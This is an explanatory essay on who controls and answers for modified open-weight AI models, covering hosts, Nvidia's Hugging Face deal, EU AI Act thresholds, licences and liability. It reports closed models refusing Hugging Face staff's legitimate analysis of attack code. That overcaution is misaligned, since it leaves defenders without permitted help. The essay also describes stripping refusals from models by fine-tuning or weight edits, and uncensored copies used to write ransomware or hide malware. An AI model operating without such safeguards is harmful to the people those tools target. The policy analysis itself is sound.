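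If the writing app uses an open model instead, the company has more choices. It can fine-tune the model on crime fiction, choose a host that doesn't filter violence, or switch hosts without changing models. It can also keep the same version for years, whereas a closed lab may retire a model its customers like. Two hosts may serve the same model at different precision, so the same prompt could produce a slightly different scene on each. The novelist sees only the app and may not know which lab trained the model or who quantized it.

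Hugging Face had a practical reason to want this kind of control in 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, apparently because they treated investigating an attack much like planning one. The staff finished the analysis on their own computers with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai.

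The novelist running a model at home can change almost everything except its original training, and can partly undo that training by choosing a version that someone has fine-tuned or modified to remove refusals. The system prompt is the easiest part to change. It can set the story's tone and rules, but it can't give the model writing ability that it didn't gain in training.

Many home users probably accept whatever their program offers first. This gives the program's makers and the repackagers a good deal of influence, because they decide which models appear at the top of a list and which 4-bit version a beginner gets. A GGUF file also contains the conversation format, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply should begin. If the person who converted the model gets this wrong, a good model can ramble or answer its own questions, and the user may well blame the lab.

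Few users could check how their model was modified, even if they wanted to. A novelist, for example, might download a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tuned models, each with its own maker and training data. The original lab's model card may run to many pages, but the card for the downloaded file could be a few automatically generated lines.

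## Who controls hosting and who is responsible in law

Hobbyists can share models for free mainly because Hugging Face, where they usually put their work, pays to store and send the files of public models. A 4-bit copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 40 GB, so a thousand downloads means sending about 40 terabytes.

Hugging Face also controls much of the software they use. It develops the training libraries Transformers, PEFT and TRL, and in February 2026 it took in ggml.ai, whose developers maintain llama.cpp (Intelligibberish, *Open-Source AI Wins*, 2026). llama.cpp has an open licence, so others could continue it without Hugging Face. Replacing the company's storage would be much harder. On 26 November 2026 the site had 3,273,389 public model repositories (Faisal, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, 2026). The 226,310 with GGUF files held 2.56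 petabytes of weights.

### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Stanciuc (2026) calculates in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* that the price is about 86 times the company's annual revenue of $150 million. Nvidia, which already had a minority stake, expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says he approached Nvidia because open-source AI "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility" (Hajdari, *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn*).

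Nvidia's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would stay open to models from every developer, keep supporting rival chips and cloud companies, and let people build and deploy models through it without Nvidia hardware (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*).

Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* raises the question of whether Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. It could do so without breaking these promises, for example by making its own hardware the default in a menu. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, adds that Nvidia will be able to see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before news outlets do.

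The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials have also looked at Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software schedules work on supercomputers. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍) reports that the SchedMD deal raised similar worries about access and that Nvidia made a similar promise.

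Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep the site open. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted by Axios, estimates that seven companies provide about 70% of its revenue, and some of them are developing their own chips. If models are cheap and plentiful, more businesses will want hardware to run them, and Nvidia will depend less on those seven. Nvidia therefore has reason to welcome open models from everyone, but much less reason to improve llama.cpp on Apple computers.

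Huang's promises also leave open which modified models the site will keep. That depends on its content policy.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems" and content meant to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. The company can remove content and close accounts, and users who disagree can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body, according to the archive's page on the whole policy, *Hugging Face Content Policy*.

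Hugging Face also considers milder measures if users flag a model as high risk. It may make the model less visible, ask its owner to make it private, or gate it so that people must meet some condition before downloading it. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), the company said it encouraged users and model owners to settle conflicts themselves, "intervening only when necessary".

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. But Stokel-Walker found that the same account still offered another version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, although access was now gated. A different account offered a version described as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and said it had tested the model by generating ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

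The word "designed" makes the policy difficult to apply. Nobody can tell from a model's weights what it was designed for, and the same file could help a criminal or a company testing its own network. If the host judges by the name and description instead, an uploader can keep the model online by changing them.

GitHub has the same difficulty with code. It allows security tools that have both good and bad uses, and assumes that people who post them mean well. For AI tools that could produce banned material, such as sexual images of people without their consent, GitHub considers the context, including how the maker markets the tool. A rule like this could explain why Hugging Face removed the model with the incriminating name and kept the related model with a plain name. It can't explain why the other account's model stayed. Perhaps somebody had complained about the removed model but not about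 that one.

### Ollama and the other hosts

Many people who run models at home rarely need to visit Hugging Face, because Ollama has its own registry. When a user enters a model's name, the program downloads the file listed under it, usually a 4-bit copy, along with a conversation format and default settings. Ollama therefore decides which model each name refers to. In early 2025, a user who asked for "deepseek-r1" without giving a size got a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, rather than R1 itself.

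Anyone with an account can upload to Ollama as well, so a file can remain there after Hugging Face disables it. In November 2026 a security researcher scanned every public model on Hugging Face and found five GGUF repositories with a hidden Windows trojan and tampered conversation templates. At least two of the five offered "uncensored" models. Hugging Face disabled them after 2,428 downloads, but Faisal reported that one copy was still available on Ollama. Five repositories is a tiny share of more than three million, but people who want a model without refusals often have to get it from an anonymous stranger, which gives attackers an obvious way to disguise malware.

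In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would ban models of real people, which some users had been using to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Its users organised an archiving effort on Discord and uploaded thousands of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai had acted under pressure from payment processors, which neither make nor host models but are hard to ignore for a site that needs to take payments.

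### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. Providers must document the model, follow a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If they release the model under a free and open licence, they can skip much of the documentation, unless the model is among the most capable, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also assess and reduce those risks.

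Guidelines published by the European Commission (2025) in July 2025 cover when someone who changes a model and shares it also becomes a provider. According to the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the modifier's duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains.

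A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Suppose that a developer trained an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens, and a hobbyist then fine-tunes it on 10 million:

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Original training | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that, the threshold | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| The hobbyist's fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The hobbyist would have to do 500,000 times as much training to reach the threshold, which here is 5 trillion tokens. Only the number of tokens matters because the number of weights is the same in both calculations. A LoRA adapter needs even less computing than full fine-tuning.

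Hobbyists often can't find out how much computing training the original model took. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fixed thresholds that the guidelines give for such cases. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. Even the lower threshold is about 70,000 times what the hobbyist used.

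Large companies will rarely reach the threshold either. Thomson Reuters used up to 200 billion tokens on Qwen3.5. Under the token rule, that would make it a provider only if Alibaba had trained the original model on fewer than 600 billion tokens, and developers of large models now use many trillions.

The amount of compute used is a poor measure of some of the changes that hobbyists make. Merging models involves no training. Removing a refusal direction only requires running some prompts through the model and altering its weights, so by this measure the change is almost zero, even if the model goes from refusing most harmful requests to answering most of them.

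A hobbyist who removes a model's refusals very probably isn't a provider under the present guidance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only one it specifies is passing the one-third threshold. That threshold is only an indicator, though, and the law blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that the Commission expects to assess changes case by case. The Commission could therefore argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. Other laws, such as those against fraud, still apply to what people do with the model.

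The Commission doesn't appear to have changed the test since. It published its guidelines on the scope of the general-purpose rules on 18 July 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the same subject to 18 July 2026, but it probably got the year wrong. The Commission gained powers to enforce the rules in August 2026. Until then, its AI Office had relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, which it expected to continue and intensify, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

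### Whether licences bind derivatives

A developer can also set conditions through a licence. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, bans certain uses and requires anyone who shares a derivative to include the agreement and begin the model's name with "Llama 3". These conditions are meant to follow the model from one person to the next, but derivatives often carry a looser licence than the models they were made from. This means many uploaders either ignore the conditions or don't know about them.

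To enforce its license terms, a developer has to find the derivative, show that it came from the licensed model, and deal with an uploader who may be anonymous. If the developer believes the upload infringes its copyright, it can send Hugging Face a takedown notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the developer then has 14 US business days to take legal action. The developer might also have to persuade a court that weights can be copyrighted even though a training program calculated them, and the law on that is unsettled.

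Developers have disclosed little about how they enforce their usage rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that, of ten leading developers examined in 2023, all published which uses they banned but only three said how they enforced the bans. No one seems to have published a count of how many derivatives comply. Companies probably take licences more seriously than hobbyists do, because they have customers, money and a reputation to lose.

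By 2026, open model licences also set fewer conditions to enforce. AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means* reports that Llama was the only leading family of open models still under a custom licence. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5 under the permissive MIT licence.

### American policy on open weights

In the United States, much of the argument in 2026 was about whether to restrict open weights at all. On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly offer closed models, and that Anthropic had not signed. By 2 August the letter had 235 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thinks the letter was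 clearly meant to counter any wish in government to ban or limit open models on safety grounds.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that those defending computer systems need models as capable as the attackers'. They also say that outsiders can find and fix flaws in open models, and that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

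These are good arguments against a ban, but nothing in the letter establishes who should be held responsible when a modified model causes harm. A standard of demonstrated harm is also hard to meet for models that people run privately at home. The security company CrowdStrike was one of the first signatories. In November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Transformer that models with their refusals removed were "certainly problematic".

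The White House also treated American open models leniently. An executive order in June provided for the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August officials told AI companies how this would work. American open-weight models would be exempt, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities would go through voluntary testing. An open model might still face review later if its abilities improved sharply, according to the Chinese state news agency 新华网 (2026), in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*. The government had not published the framework by October, and it remains unclear which models it covers, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

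A Senate draft bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Another bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China issued a joint report on companies that deploy Chinese open models. It finds that much of this use is hard to track and recommends that Americans "Know What Is Running". Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding program (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). As of mid-October, the government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open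 models, but it was restricting them in other ways, such as through procurement rules (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

Any American restriction on publishing weights may also raise a free-speech question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech but thinks a licensing system should protect speech either way.

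### Who should carry the duties

Suppose a shop's support assistant tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined. The shop downloaded the assistant's model from Hugging Face. A lab had released the original model openly, a hobbyist had fine-tuned it, and somebody else had quantized it. The original model would have warned the customer. The shop, Hugging Face, the lab and the two people who modified the model all had some part in the accident.

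The lab has the most money and knows the model best. Only the lab can take certain precautions, such as filtering the original training data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But a lab can't stop strangers from undoing its safety training, and if it had to pay for all the harm they caused, its lawyers would probably advise it never to release weights.

A narrower duty would be more workable. The lab would have to test how dangerous its model becomes after foreseeable modifications and act on the results. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it would have done little for the shop's customer, because such tests don't cover bad advice about cleaning products.

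The hobbyist who fine-tuned the model caused the change and may be the only person who knows what was in the data. It seems fair to blame someone who deliberately trains a model to help with fraud. This hobbyist, however, may only have wanted a friendlier tone, and had no idea that a shop would use the result. Legal duties on everyone who modifies a model would also be hard to enforce against people who are anonymous or live abroad, so the burden would fall mostly on those who use their real names.

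Hosts are much easier to find, and they can take a file down within hours. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls on open weights can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A site with three million models looks like one. But a host liable for every model would delete anything doubtful, including models that safety researchers need, and the Civitai case suggests that much of it would reappear elsewhere. After the sale, a chipmaker's subsidiary would be making these decisions.

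Hosts can check facts about a model more easily than they can judge an uploader's intentions. They can scan files for malware, as one researcher did for the whole of Hugging Face. They could also require uploaders to name the parent model, keep its licence attached and say whether they have removed the model's refusals. Some uploaders would lie, but honest ones would no longer leave these things out by accident.

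The shop had the best chance of preventing this accident. It chose the model, wrote the system prompt, knew the public would rely on the answers, and could have tested the exact file it deployed. The AI Act already gives duties to those who deploy AI in areas it considers high-risk, such as hiring, though a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules. Making deployers responsible also leaves hobbyists free to experiment. But a shop can't judge a model properly from a sparse description, which is a good reason to ask hosts and modifiers for better records even if the shop pays for the harm.

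None of this works when the deployer is a person at home who wants to hurt somebody. That person won't test the model for safety or read its description for warnings. Police can act afterwards if they find out, but the lab may be the only party that could have made the model less useful for causing harm, by leaving dangerous material out of its training data or withholding the weights.
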